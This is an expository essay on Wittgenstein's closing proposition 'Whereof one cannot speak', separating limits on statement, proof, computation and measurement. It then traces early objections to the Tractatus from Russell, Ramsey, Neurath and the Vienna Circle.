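# Wittgenstein's "Whereof one cannot speak" and the limits of formal systems, computation and measurement

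## The sentence and four limits it is used to describe

"Whereof one cannot speak, thereof one must be silent" is proposition 7 and the last sentence of Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, a short book on logic and language first published in German in 1921. People have since quoted it far from its original context, in arguments about what logic can state, what mathematics can prove, what a computer can work out and what numbers leave out. These are four different limits, although the word "cannot" is used for all of them.

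The original German is *Wovon man nicht sprechen kann, darüber muss man schweigen*. The English above comes from the 1922 translation published under C. K. Ogden's name. Frank Ramsey, then a mathematics undergraduate, did most of the translating, as the philosopher A. W. Moore recounts in a review quoted in Language Hat's *Mind the Plinth*. David Pears and Brian McGuinness published the other standard translation in 1961 and revised it in 1974. Their revised version reads "What we cannot speak about we must pass over in silence." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein* (2002) prints both English versions of the sentence side by side.

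The thought appears twice in the book, in the preface and at the end. In the preface, Wittgenstein summarizes the whole book in two halves, "What can be said at all can be said clearly" and then the demand for silence. The German differs only in the verb, which is *reden* (talk) in the preface and *sprechen* (speak) at the end. Ogden's translation uses "speak" in both places, while Pears and McGuinness distinguish the two verbs. Hacker, in *Was He Trying to Whistle It?*, treats the ending as a repetition of the preface.

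Wittgenstein (1889–1951) came from a rich industrial family in Vienna. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he began studying aeronautical engineering in Manchester in 1908 and grew interested in the philosophy of mathematics. He went to see the logician Gottlob Frege, who advised him to study with Bertrand Russell in Cambridge. When war came he joined the Austrian army, and he drafted the *Tractatus* as a soldier. Rée, in *Silence Please*, puts its length at little more than twenty thousand words. Its seven main propositions are numbered 1 to 7. They begin with "The world is everything that is the case", move through facts, thoughts and propositions, and end with silence. Every main proposition except 7 has comments, which are numbered with decimals, so 4.1 is a comment on 4, and 4.12 is a comment on 4.1.

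Readers also disagree about the word "must". Daily Nous' *The Influence of Translations in Philosophy* (2024) reports that Damion Searls, who published a new translation that year, takes the point to be "We mustn't try to say what cannot be said." Charles Pigden, in a comment under the article, objected that this makes the sentence a plain prohibition. The German *muss*, like "must", can mean that people ought to keep silent or that they have no alternative. If they have no alternative, the sentence is true but trivial, since nobody says what nobody can say. If they ought to keep silent, the sentence forbids something impossible, which is odd. Pigden suggests that readers mentally add "meaningfully". The sentence would then forbid something people actually do, since they do produce words on subjects about which they cannot speak meaningfully. Caws, in *Tractatus 7.1*, instead thinks we stay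 silent "because we can't help it".

### The terms

For Wittgenstein, a *proposition* is a sentence that says how things stand and so is true or false. "It is raining" is a proposition, but the command "Shut the window" is not. His German word, *Satz*, can also mean "sentence". In *Concluding Dialogue*, by Beaney, Van der Does and Stokhof, Beaney grants that no English word has the same range of meaning, but defends "proposition" as the closest and adds that Wittgenstein endorsed it. An *elementary proposition* is the simplest kind, made only of names. Wittgenstein used letters such as p and q for these and held that none of them implies or contradicts another.

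A *truth-function* is a compound proposition whose truth depends only on whether its parts are true. "It is raining and it is cold" is a truth-function of its two halves. "Anna believes that it is raining" does not look like one, because Anna believes some true things and some false ones. Wittgenstein argued that this appearance is misleading.

Two elementary propositions can be true or false in four combinations. A truth-function gives a verdict on each combination, so there are 2⁴ = 16 of them, and Wittgenstein wrote out all sixteen. For n elementary propositions there are 2ⁿ combinations and 2 to the power 2ⁿ truth-functions; three propositions already give 256. Two of the sixteen look like this:

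| p | q | if p then q | p or not p |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| false | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | false | true | true |

Every entry in the last column is true, so "p or not p" is a *tautology*, a proposition that is true however things stand and therefore gives no information about the world. Wittgenstein's example is that someone who knows only that it is raining or not raining knows nothing about the weather.

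A *formal system* is a language with exact rules for which strings count as sentences and which steps count as proofs. In a toy example, every row of strokes is a sentence, the single stroke | is the only axiom (starting point), and the only rule lets you add two strokes to a row you already have. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The list |, |||, ||||| is a proof of the row of five, while the row of two has no proof. You can check this without knowing what the strokes mean. Wittgenstein described proof in logic similarly, as forming propositions out of others "by mere symbolic rules".

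An *algorithm* is a finite list of instructions that someone can follow step by step without judgement, such as the school method for long multiplication. A function is *computable* if an algorithm yields its values, so multiplication is computable. A question is *decidable* if an algorithm always gives the correct yes-or-no answer. "Is this truth-function a tautology?" is decidable, because anyone can fill in the truth table and check whether every entry in the last column is true.

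A question can be undecidable only if it has infinitely many instances. A single question, such as whether it rained in Vienna on the day Caesar died, is decidable because one program prints "yes", another prints "no", and one of the two is right, even if nobody will ever know which.

A *metalanguage* is a language used to talk about another language, the *object language*. In "The German word *Schnee* has six letters", English is the metalanguage and German is the object language.

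### Four things "cannot" may mean

Someone who says that a concept or skill "cannot be formalised" may mean that it cannot be stated in a given language, proved in a given system, settled by any algorithm, or measured by anyone. Later sections use these distinctions and also discuss whether each limit is *relative* to one language or system or *absolute*, holding for all of them.

The first limit is on what a notation can state. A chess scoresheet records every move of a game but has no sign for a player's hesitation. Wittgenstein gives a more technical example, using the logical notation (x).fx, which means "everything is f". He considers two simpler alternatives. The first is "Gen. fx", but he objects that we would not know what had been generalised: "Gen. x loves y" might mean that everybody loves y or that x loves everybody. The second, f(x_g), marks the variable but leaves the scope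 unclear, so with "not" in front it could mean "not everything is f" or "nothing is f".

Both limits are relative. A player can write "long think" in the margin, and the standard notation does what the substitutes fail to do. But Wittgenstein also made an absolute claim, that no language can state its *logical form*, which is what a proposition must share with a fact in order to depict it. The next section covers his argument for this claim.

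A claim can be stated clearly and still be impossible to prove. A prosecutor may have a clear charge and a guilty defendant and still lose, because the only evidence is a confession that the court's rules exclude. In mathematics, the axioms of group theory cover operations that can be combined and undone, such as adding numbers or rearranging cards. The order of two operations never matters in addition, but it can matter when rearranging three cards, A B C. Swapping the first two and then the last two gives B C A, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives C A B. Anything provable from the axioms holds in every group, so neither "order never matters" nor its denial can be proved from them.

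A limit on proof is always relative to a system, because an unproved sentence can be added as an axiom, which gives it a one-line proof in the new system. It can still be true that every system of a certain kind leaves some sentence or other unproved, and Gödel proved a claim of this form in 1931. It does not follow that one particular sentence is unprovable in every system, just as the fact that everyone has a mother does not imply that one woman is everyone's mother.

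No algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program would eventually stop or run forever on a machine with unlimited memory. This result goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Similarly, no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. Yuri Matiyasevich showed this in 1970 by completing a proof that others had begun.

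A different programming language or a faster machine does not remove these limits, so long as "algorithm" means what Turing took it to mean. But the limits do depend on how wide a range of questions we ask about. It is easy to tell whether an equation of the form ax + by = c, where a and b are not both zero, has a whole-number solution. We find the largest number that divides both a and b, and check whether it also divides c. For example, 6x + 10y = 15 has no whole-number solution, because 2 does not divide 15.

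*Measurement* means assigning numbers to things so that relations among the numbers match relations among the things. For example, the longer of two planks gets the larger number of centimetres. No instrument, however good, could give rock, paper and scissors numbers for strength so that the one with the larger number always wins. Rock would need a larger number than scissors, scissors a larger one than paper, and paper a larger one than rock, so rock's number would have to be larger than itself.

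A more technical case is a buyer who ranks houses by safety and looks at garden size only to break exact ties. If safety and garden size both vary continuously, the ranking can't be reproduced by giving each house a single number. Each level of safety would need its own stretch of the number line, from its smallest garden to its largest, that overlapped no other stretch. Every stretch contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of safety, and there are fewer.

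But two numbers per house are enough. We can also number rock, paper and scissors by placing them round a clock face and letting each beat the one behind it. Both limits therefore depend on which numbers we choose and which relation they have to match, and an absolute claim would need to cover every such choice. Often, too, "nobody can measure this" means only that nobody has measured it yet. For example, people could tell hotter from colder long before anyone had a thermometer.

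None of the four limits implies the others. Another example comes from a language of first-order logic (the ordinary logic of "every" and "some") that describes the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, with "less than" as its only mathematical term. No formula in it picks out exactly the even numbers. If the language also has a sign for addition, a formula can define them as the numbers equal to some number plus itself.

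| Case | State it? | Prove it? | Settle it by algorithm? | Measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a number is even | Not with "less than" alone | Yes, in ordinary arithmetic | Yes, by the last digit | Yes, by the remainder after dividing by 2 |
| Whether order matters in a group | Yes | Not from the group axioms | Yes, for any finite group, by trying every pair | Yes: for three cards, order makes no difference in 18 of 36 pairs |
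| Whether a program ever stops | Yes | Yes, for each one that does stop, by a record of its run | Not for all programs | Yes, by counting steps until it stops |
| Which hand wins at rock, paper, scissors | Yes | Yes, from the rules | Yes | Not on a scale of strength |

The rows are slightly simplified. A system cannot prove a statement that its own language cannot express, so the "yes" for proof in the top row depends on moving to a richer language.

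If a formal system could prove, for every program, whether it stops, and never proved a wrong answer, an algorithm could settle the question for any program by searching through the system's proofs one by one. No algorithm can do this for every program, so every reliable formal system leaves some program for which it proves neither answer. A particular program may still be easy to settle. For example, a one-sentence proof is enough to show that a program whose only instruction is "repeat this line" never stops.

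Wittgenstein wrote at 6.5 of the Tractatus, "If a question can be put at all, then it can also be answered." He did not say by what method, and in 1921 nobody had yet defined "algorithm" precisely enough to prove that no algorithm could answer a given question.

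## How the Tractatus draws the limit of what can be said, 1914 to 1921

Wittgenstein had the idea behind the limit by April 1914, when he dictated notes on logic to the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, who was visiting him in Norway. According to Hacker, these notes already contain the claim that language has logical properties that nobody can state. Stating them would require a language without those properties, which Wittgenstein thought would not be a proper language. He was arguing against Russell's theory of types, which sorts things, properties and relations into levels and bans certain combinations to prevent paradoxes. The theory has to state, for instance, that M is a thing and not a property. Wittgenstein replied that "M is a thing" is nonsense, and that we already see what it is meant to say when we see the sign "M".

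In September 1914 Wittgenstein, by then in the army, wrote in his notebook about a Paris court that used dolls and other models to represent the people and cars in a road accident. By placing a toy car against a doll, a witness claims that the car hit the person. The witness may be wrong, but everyone in court can understand the claim before deciding whether to believe it. Wittgenstein thought sentences work the same way.

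### The argument about form

The *Tractatus* turns this comparison into what philosophers call the picture theory. The argument that nobody can state logical form goes like this:

1. A picture is itself a fact. Its parts stand for things, and the way the parts are combined represents the things as combined in that way (2.131 to 2.15).
2. This works only if the things could be combined as the parts are. Wittgenstein calls this possibility the picture's "form of representation", and the picture must have it in common with reality (2.151 to 2.17).
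3. A picture represents its object from outside, which is why it can be right or wrong. It cannot get outside its own form, so it cannot represent that form and only displays it (2.172 to 2.174).
4. Some pictures are spatial and some are not, but every picture has logical form in common with what it represents (2.18 to 2.182).
5. Propositions are pictures (4.01).
6. So no proposition can represent logical form. For that, we would have to "put ourselves with the propositions outside logic" (4.12).

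Wittgenstein adds that propositions *show* their logical form, and that "What can be shown cannot be said" (4.1212). He introduces the contrast earlier, at 4.022, where he writes that a proposition shows what the world would be like if it were true, and says that the world is like that. The propositions "a is red" and "a is round" also show that they are about the same object, although neither says so.

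Wittgenstein claims that propositions are pictures, though he admits that a printed sentence does not look like a picture of anything. A musical score does not look like music either, but a musician can get the symphony from the score by following a rule, and another rule makes it possible to get the symphony from the groove of a gramophone record (4.0141). He also points out that we understand sentences we have never met before, provided we know the words. This would be hard to explain if each sentence were a name we had to learn separately, but it is easy to explain if a sentence is a new arrangement of familiar parts, like the toys in court.

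The Tractatus holds that a picture cannot represent its own form. Having the form does not by itself explain this, because a sentence can describe a feature that it has. "Some English sentences have six words" is an English sentence of six words. The failure of one kind of picture is not enough either, because another kind of description may succeed. A photograph cannot depict what makes photographs spatial, but someone can describe this in words. Wittgenstein argues that logical form cannot be described in some other way like this, because every description has logical form too.

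The remark that pictures can be right or wrong gives better support. Saying that a sentence has six words rules out its having seven. Wittgenstein requires every proposition to allow two possibilities, that reality agrees with it or that it does not (4.023). Hacker calls this requirement bipolarity. But an object could not have lacked its logical form, so a sentence ascribing that form to it would rule nothing out. Hacker's example is that Cambridge blue is lighter than Oxford blue. These very colours could not have stood the other way round, so by the rules of the *Tractatus* nobody can say that one is lighter. The sentences "The Cambridge flag is light blue" and "The Oxford flag is dark blue" show it instead.

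The argument depends on accepting that whatever we can say might have been false. This is hard to accept, because most people would say that they have just read a true statement about two blues. Wittgenstein applied the same requirement to mathematics, where he called equations "pseudo-propositions" (6.2).

### Anna loves Ben

Wittgenstein's own example is "aRb", where a and b are names and R marks a relation between them. "Anna loves Ben" and "Ben loves Anna" contain the same words but make different claims because the words are arranged differently. At 3.1432 Wittgenstein writes that the fact that "a" stands in a certain relation to "b" says that a stands in the relation R to b. He rejects the more natural description, that the complex sign "aRb" says this. In our example, the fact that the written name "Anna" comes before "loves" and "Ben" after it says that Anna loves Ben. We could even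 leave out the verb and write one name above the other, as an office chart puts a manager above an employee.

Diamond, in *Wittgenstein's Impatient Reply to Russell*, stresses that you can see this just by looking. The sentence and the situation have the same form, since one has two names in a relation and the other has two people in a relation. No additional sign represents the fact that love relates two people.

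Suppose somebody tries to describe the arrangement in words and writes, "Anna's name stands to the left of Ben's name." This sentence is true, but it also depends on how its words are arranged, since swapping "Anna" and "Ben" makes it false. Describing that arrangement takes another sentence, which has an arrangement of its own. A list does not help, because "Anna, Ben, loving" makes no claim about anybody until someone puts the items together in the right way.

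So every sentence relies on some arrangement that it does not describe, but another sentence may describe it, as the sentence about left and right did. The regress alone therefore shows only a relative limit, not that there is an arrangement no sentence can describe. To get an absolute limit, Wittgenstein has to say that the sentence about left and right described the ink and missed the logical form. This again depends on the requirement of yes or no, because logical form could not have been otherwise and so leaves nothing for a sentence to rule out.

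Diamond also warns that relational sentences are an unusually easy case. She quotes a later remark in which Wittgenstein criticised theories of this kind for taking one clear, intuitive case and announcing that it shows how things are in every case. "It is thawing", for example, does not contain two names in a visible relation. The *Tractatus* answers that a full analysis would bring out the hidden structure, but Wittgenstein never carried out such an analysis or gave an example of an elementary proposition.

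### A limit drawn from inside

In the preface, Wittgenstein explains that he draws the limit in language because drawing a limit to thinking would require us to think both sides of it, including what cannot be thought. He therefore describes how repeatedly applying one logical operation to elementary propositions produces everything that can be said. Anything that cannot be produced this way is "simply nonsense".

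Diamond explains the method with an example from Wittgenstein's later lectures. Someone with a ruler and a pair of compasses with a fixed opening can draw a square, bisect the angles to get an octagon, and go on to sixteen sides, thirty-two and so on. This person keeps trying to draw a polygon with a hundred sides. Then somebody proves that the number of sides is always a power of two, so the series goes from 64 to 128, and the person gives up. The method just doesn't produce a hundred-sided polygon, though nothing has fenced it off. Diamond borrows a comparison from the philosopher Peter Sullivan, who says that geometry limits space in this way, without keeping any points out.

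The comparison with the polygons is helpful, but with them we know where to start and can follow each step. Wittgenstein thought we did not know what the elementary propositions were, so nobody can carry out his construction to check whether it produces a disputed sentence.

A. W. Moore, in *On Saying and Showing*, imagines a very limited language in which every sentence has the form "X is at (i, j)", where (i, j) is a position on a map grid. Its speakers can say that the lighthouse is at (3, 5), but they cannot say where (3, 5) is, though they must know this to use the language. Moore suggests that what can be shown is a framework, and what can be said is how things fill it. He recognizes that the comparison is imperfect, because with a few more words the speakers could explain that (3, 5) is the northern tip of the island, whereas Wittgenstein means things that no possible language could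 say.

### Objects, the self and the existence of the world

Hacker sorts the things that the *Tractatus* treats as unsayable into ten groups. Some of the reasons for excluding them are much better than others.

The *Tractatus* distinguishes ordinary concepts, such as "book", from *formal concepts*, such as "object", "fact", "function" and "number" (4.126 to 4.1272). "There are two books" can be true or false, and in logical notation it becomes "there is an x and a y such that x is a book and y is a book". "There are two objects" can't be written in the same way, because x and y already stand for objects and there is nothing left to write after "such that". On Wittgenstein's view "There are objects" is therefore nonsense, and so is "1 is a number". His own book is full of sentences about objects, facts and propositions, and at 6.54 he accepts that they are nonsense too.

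For the same reason, we cannot say how many objects there are. Russell needed an axiom of infinity, the assumption that there are infinitely many things. Wittgenstein answered that there being infinitely many names with different meanings would show what this axiom is meant to say (5.535).

A logician today would finish the broken sentence with "x is not the same thing as y". Standard logic accepts the result as an ordinary sentence, true if there are at least two things. Wittgenstein blocks this by removing the sign for identity. He gives different objects different letters, so he never needs to write that x is or is not y (5.53). He argues that calling two things identical is nonsense, and that calling one thing identical with itself says nothing (5.5303). Anyone who keeps the sign can say how many objects there are, so this limit seems to depend on the notation.

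Wittgenstein has a second reason. In the *Tractatus* every imaginable world contains the same objects (2.022 to 2.023), so their number could not have been different, and a sentence stating it would rule nothing out. This limit is absolute, but the argument for it will convince only readers who already accept his account of objects.

At 5.631 Wittgenstein imagines writing a book called *The World as I Found It*. He would report on his body and which parts of it obey his will, but he would never come across the subject, the "I" that does the thinking. He compares the subject to an eye, which is not part of what it sees. For him, the subject is a limit of the world and not a thing in it, so no description of the world includes it. He still allows talk about people, since he says that psychology deals with the human being, body and soul (5.641). He also thinks that solipsism, the view that only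 my own mind and its contents exist, points to something correct, which shows itself but cannot be said (5.62).

The comparison with the eye supports less than this. Moore considers a full description of what someone sees that refers to nothing outside the visual field. Such a description cannot specify the person's viewpoint, although words like "left" and "right" make it obvious that there is one. A bystander can easily specify it, and Moore points out that this is because the visual field is part of a larger space that also contains the viewer. Wittgenstein needs a case with no larger space, and the eye is not such a case.

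At 6.44 Wittgenstein also calls it mystical that the world exists at all, as opposed to how things stand in it. He gives hardly any argument for this. Elsewhere he says that the "experience" we need to understand logic is that something *is*, but that this is no experience (5.552).

Whether we can say that the world exists depends on what this means. If it means that some state of affairs exists, we can say it, at least when the elementary propositions are finite in number. If there were only two, p and q, then "p or q" would say that at least one of the two states of affairs exists. This rules out the case in which neither exists, so it is a legitimate proposition. If "the world exists" means that there are objects at all, we cannot say it, for the reasons already given for "There are objects". Neither reading requires a separate argument about the mystical.

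### Does the argument also exclude ethics?

None of these arguments is about good or bad. "Lying is wrong" does not look like an attempt to describe what sentences share with facts, so Wittgenstein needs another reason to exclude it. He argues at 6.41 that everything that happens in the world is accidental, and that a genuine value would not be. Since propositions can only describe how things happen to be, "there can be no ethical propositions" (6.42).

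Wittgenstein's premise that all facts are accidental comes partly from the picture theory. If every proposition can be true or false, then whatever it states could have been otherwise. The rest comes from his claim that the only necessity is logical necessity (6.37).

But someone can accept that premise and still state ethical views in propositions, by holding that value is accidental too. Suppose an action is good if it reduces suffering. Then a vaccination campaign was good because of what it happened to do, and with a contaminated batch it might have been bad. To exclude this view, Wittgenstein has to add that real value never depends on what happens, which is a claim about ethics rather than language. He did believe this, and says at 6.422 that an action's consequences must be irrelevant and that any ethical reward or punishment lies in the action itself. De Mesel (2023) notes in *Ethics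 in the Tractatus* that this rules out consequentialism, the view that an action's results make it right or wrong.

The *Tractatus* still poses a problem for a consequentialist. The vaccination campaign might not have reduced suffering, but the principle that suffering is bad does not seem contingent in this way. If the principle could not have been false, then it is not a proposition by the standards of the *Tractatus*. A consequentialist can therefore state any number of facts about the vaccine, but cannot state the principle that makes those facts count in its favour.

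Wittgenstein best illustrated the premise in a 1929 lecture on ethics, which Feng-Wei Wu quotes in *Wittgenstein and the Unwritten Part of the Tractatus*. If I play tennis badly and say I don't want to play better, you will let the matter drop, but if I tell you a preposterous lie and say I don't want to behave better, you will answer that I ought to want to. Playing tennis badly matters only to someone with a certain aim, whereas the lie is bad whatever the liar wants. Its badness could still depend on other facts, though, such as the harm the lie does.

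Like ethics, logic is not accidental, and Wittgenstein calls both "transcendental" (6.13 and 6.421). In his notebooks he wrote that ethics "must be a condition of the world, like logic". De Mesel takes the parallel to be that logic makes meaningful sentences possible and ethics makes a meaningful life possible. On this reading, an action has meaning only as part of a life, just as a name has meaning only in a sentence. The comparison between actions and names is De Mesel's, not Wittgenstein's, but it gives "transcendental" the same sense in both places.

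De Mesel also says that the parallel between logic and ethics is limited. We can tell from its signs alone that a tautology is true, and this shows something about logic. "Lying is wrong" is not a tautology, and we cannot tell from its signs whether to agree with it. Wittgenstein says that the inexpressible "shows itself" (6.522), and with "aRb" we can look at the page and see what he means. For ethics he offers only hints: the world of a happy person is a different world from that of an unhappy one (6.43), and people who have come to see the sense of life after long doubt could not then say what it was (6.521). These remarks may be true, but they are not evidence that ethics shows itself as logical form does.

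It is unclear how much moral talk the exclusion rules out. Christensen's *So Too it is Impossible for There to Be Propositions of Ethics* argues that it covers only philosophical attempts to say how life can have value or meaning at all, and that Wittgenstein never tells people to stop talking about right and wrong in daily life. The wording of 6.42 is broader, since it rules out every ethical proposition. But much moral talk was never propositional in Wittgenstein's sense. For example, "Don't lie to her" is a command, and commands are neither true nor false.

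### The letters of 1919

Russell read the manuscript in the summer of 1919 and wrote to Wittgenstein on 13 August. According to Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 57875* (2014), a catalogue entry for the letter, he enclosed a list of queries. He said he was convinced by what he took to be the main contention, that the propositions of logic are tautologies. Wittgenstein, still a prisoner of war in Italy, replied on 19 August in a letter with a long postscript on the queries, as Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 58635* (2011) records.

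"Now I'm afraid you have not really got hold of my main contention," Wittgenstein wrote in a letter, as Diamond prints it. His main point was the theory of what propositions can express and what they can only show, which he believed was "the cardinal problem of philosophy". Tautologies were only a corollary. In the same letter, Hacker reports, he explained that two names with different meanings show what people want to express by saying "there are two things".

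The phrase about the cardinal problem is odd, because a theory is not a problem. Diamond takes the problem to be how to make the limit of expression completely clear, so that we see that everything sayable lies inside it and how the things we say show what we cannot say. On this reading, the demand for silence comes at the end of long work on what can be said and is not a way of avoiding that work.

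The letter to Russell is mostly about logic, but later that year Wittgenstein wrote about ethics to Ludwig von Ficker, an Austrian editor who he hoped would publish the book. nLab, an online reference work, reproduces part of the letter in German. Wittgenstein tells Ficker that the book's point is ethical, and that he had once meant to explain this in a sentence in the preface. He says his work consists of two parts, the one he is sending and everything he has *not* written, and that "precisely this second part is the important one". He also says the book draws the limit of the ethical "from within, as it were".

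Wittgenstein badly wanted a publisher, so he had a motive for making a book on logic sound more inviting. But he had expressed the same attitude in April 1917, when he had no book to sell, in a letter to his friend Paul Engelmann about a poem by Ludwig Uhland. In the poem, a count brings a sprig of hawthorn home from a crusade, plants it, and sits under the tree as an old man, and Uhland draws no moral. Wittgenstein thought the poem magnificent and wrote that nothing gets lost "if only you do not try to utter what is unutterable". Hacker quotes this letter along with Engelmann's later testimony that, for Wittgenstein, what we must be silent about is all that really matters in human life.

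Readers interpret the unwritten part differently. McManus (2022) suggests that the ethical point may be a kind of openness to the world, and to one's own life, as a whole. This fits Wittgenstein's remark that the mystical feeling is the feeling of the world as a limited whole (6.45). Wu takes the unwritten part to be Wittgenstein's view of ethics, left out because words cannot express it, and rightly rejects the idea that he thought ethics trivial. Wu also reads the preface as an invitation to think beyond the limit of language. This is harder to accept, because Wittgenstein mentions thinking on both sides of the limit only to explain why nobody can do it.

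Ficker did not publish the book. It first appeared in a German journal, *Annalen der Naturphilosophie*, and the English edition had an introduction by Russell.

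## First objections and first uses: Russell, Ramsey and the Vienna Circle, 1922 to 1934

Russell finished his introduction to Wittgenstein's book in May 1922. Most of it explains the book, but near the end he confesses to "a certain sense of intellectual discomfort" and complains that Wittgenstein "manages to say a good deal about what cannot be said". For example, Wittgenstein puts ethics among the things nobody can express, yet still conveys his ethical opinions to readers.

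Russell also had a worry about logic. Wittgenstein accepts sentences like "Everything is f", which seem to be about all the things there are, but on Russell's reading he denies that anyone can speak of all the things there are.

### A second language, and a third

Russell grants that nobody can use a language to say anything about that language's own structure, but he suggests that a second language might describe the structure of the first. The second would have a new structure of its own, which a third could describe, and so on without end. Suppose the first language contains only sentences like "Anna loves Ben". The second has names for the words of the first, so its speakers can say that a sentence of the first language needs a name on each side of "loves".

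Russell expected Wittgenstein to answer that his theory applies unchanged to all these languages taken together. The only retort, Russell thought, would be to deny that they form a whole. Wittgenstein believed that the wholes he could not speak of existed, and they were the subject of his mysticism. But on Russell's hypothesis, the whole series of languages would be "a fiction, a mere delusion", and nothing mystical would be left. Russell called the hypothesis very difficult and saw objections to it that he did not know how to answer.

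He did not say what they were, but one is easy to find. Russell says that *every* language has a structure that another language can describe. If the language he says this in belongs to the series, he is using it to talk about itself and the languages above it, which the series was supposed to make unnecessary. If the languages form no whole, it is unclear what "every language" covers. The lack of a last language also does not prove that there is no whole. There is no last whole number, yet we can still say that every whole number has a successor.

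The reply Russell expected is also incomplete. Even if each language leaves some structure undescribed, there need not be one structure that they all leave undescribed. Wittgenstein believes there is such a structure, the logical form that every picture shares with reality, but his argument that it is unsayable rests on the premise that a proposition must be able to be false. Russell therefore showed that a limit on each language does not imply a limit common to all of them. He only sketched the idea, and Alfred Tarski worked out languages of this kind in the 1930s.

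*"Showing" in the "Tractatus"*, a study of why Russell and Wittgenstein talked past each other, offers a further argument in Wittgenstein's favor. A proposition gives us information we don't already have. But anyone who understands a proposition already knows logical form, so no proposition can inform them of it. This would apply to the second and third languages as much as to the first.

The argument proves less than Wittgenstein needs. A grammar of English written in English is useless to someone who knows no English, but it may still be true. Even native speakers can learn from it, since they put "big" before "red" without noticing that they follow a rule. At most, then, the argument shows that nobody can *first* learn logical form from a sentence, though somebody may still be able to state it.

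### Ramsey's objection

Ramsey, who had done most of the translating, reviewed the *Tractatus* in October 1923, when he was twenty. R. B. Braithwaite, who edited Ramsey's *The Foundations of Mathematics* (1931), warns that Ramsey wrote the review before discussing the *Tractatus* with Wittgenstein, and that Ramsey later admitted he had misunderstood it on many points.

Ramsey thought Russell had misread what the book says about totalities. Wittgenstein allows sentences about everything, but he denies that we can speak of the number of all objects, on the grounds that "object" is not a genuine concept. Ramsey wondered why we could not find that number by taking any property and adding the number of things that have it to the number that lack it. For example, if two things are red and three are not, there are five things. Wittgenstein could reply that if every imaginable world contains five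 objects, the general statement that the two groups add up to five is a tautology. But that reply would already concede something to Ramsey, because a tautology is not nonsense.

Ramsey agrees with Wittgenstein that "a exists", where "a" is a bare name, is a *pseudo-proposition*, a sentence that looks like a proposition but is not one. He objects to the further idea that such sentences stand in "some obscure relation to something inexpressible", and he gives a plainer account of why they seem to make sense.

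"The tallest tree in Vienna exists" means that exactly one thing is a tallest tree in Vienna, which we could check. If we replace the description with a bare name, there is nothing left to check, though the sentence still sounds like the original. Similarly, "He contradicted me" means that I asserted something and he asserted its negation. It does not require a separate proposition of the form "p contradicts q".

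Ramsey also considered Wittgenstein's ban on comparing two named shades. "My cushion at home is brighter than my carpet" obviously makes sense, because it describes the colours without naming them. He found this case harder than the others, and thought his account would work only if physicists, who replace colours with numbers such as wavelengths, were really analysing what we mean by colour words.

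Ramsey also suggests talking about the sentence instead of what it says. He accepts that "p is of such-and-such a form" is nonsense, but thinks that "'p' has a sense of such-and-such a form" may be all right. According to Ramsey, when a logician proves that something is a tautology, we come to recognise that certain words say nothing. That is an ordinary fact, since the same words might have meant something else.

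Together these points present Wittgenstein with a dilemma. Suppose a sentence shows us something. If we learn from it that something is so, we can complete the phrase "we learn that ...", perhaps with a remark about words, and then we have said it. If we don't, there is nothing to be silent about. Ramsey never set out the argument in this form, but he came close in a 1929 note. He wrote that if philosophy is nonsense, we must take that seriously "and not pretend, as Wittgenstein does, that it is important nonsense".

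In another remark from 1929, Ramsey wrote that "what we can't say we can't say, and we can't whistle it either". He was writing about general statements such as "All men are mortal", which look like endless conjunctions (this man is mortal, and that man, and so on) that nobody could write out. Ramsey refused to say that we mean the endless conjunction and merely lack the symbols for it. He concluded that a general statement of this kind is not a proposition but a rule for judging: if I meet a man, I shall regard him as mortal. People usually attach the dilemma to this remark, and Hacker's title *Was He Trying to Whistle It?* alludes to it. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Diamond calls the usual reading of the remark a "legend".

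Diamond is right about the context, but Ramsey takes the same attitude in both cases. He rejects the idea of a content that no symbol can express, and asks instead what people do with the sentence.

Wittgenstein could not easily answer that we can *think* what is shown but cannot say it, because in his letter to Russell of August 1919 he had equated what propositions can express with what can be thought. He could say that what is shown is an ability, such as knowing how to get "Ben loves Anna" from "Anna loves Ben", rather than a truth. This answer raises little difficulty for logic but much more for ethics, because he had told Ficker that the unwritten part of his work was the important one, and he does not describe any ability that would take its place. Some philosophers today reject the first half of the dilemma and hold that there are truths we can grasp but not state.

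### Neurath and the stopped clock

Otto Neurath, a sociologist in the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, made a similar complaint about the last sentence of the *Tractatus* in "Sociology and Physicalism". The essay dates from the early 1930s, and Ayer (1959) reprinted it in *Logical Positivism*. Neurath objected that the word "thereof" makes it sound as if there were something we cannot speak of. He agreed that someone who wants to avoid metaphysics should be silent, but he denied that there is anything to be silent about.

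Elsewhere in the essay, Neurath describes people who watch a clock run down. Because language lets them form the noun "movement", they ask where the movement has gone. Even after we explain how the clock's parts work together, a sceptic may still feel that something has been left out. Neurath thought philosophers had made the same mistake about the soul. He also thought that ethics without God was left with commands without a commander, which he likened to a "son-in-himself, who never had a father or mother".

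Neurath answered the claim that language cannot describe its own structure by arguing that language is itself a physical thing, an ordered series of sounds or marks. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Otto Neurath*, he concluded that it can describe its own structure without contradiction. Wittgenstein would say that this describes the marks but misses their logical form. Neurath's point is that nobody has explained what is missing. But while a mechanic can fully explain why a clock stopped, Neurath had no comparable account of how marks come to be true or false. Tarski soon showed that a language cannot say everything about its own truth without risking contradiction.

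### From a limit on saying to a test by observation

The Vienna Circle formed in the early 1920s around Moritz Schlick, the professor of philosophy at the University of Vienna. Its members studied the *Tractatus* in great detail (Burke and Sandner 2024, *Isotype, Logical Empiricism, and the Scientific World-Conception*). A. J. Ayer, a British philosopher who attended their meetings in 1933, reports that they accepted the book as a whole, although its hint of mysticism disturbed some of them, especially Neurath.

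Wittgenstein had argued that every proposition is a truth-function of elementary propositions, but he never said what the elementary ones were. His followers in Vienna took them to be reports of observations, and this gave them their test of meaning. If they were right, then knowing which elementary propositions would make a sentence true also means knowing which observations would confirm it. Ayer gives the slogan as "the meaning of a proposition is its method of verification". By this test, a sentence that no observation could bear on has no literal meaning, unless it is a tautology or a contradiction. "The universe is spiritual" fails because those who believe it would go on believing it whatever anyone observed.

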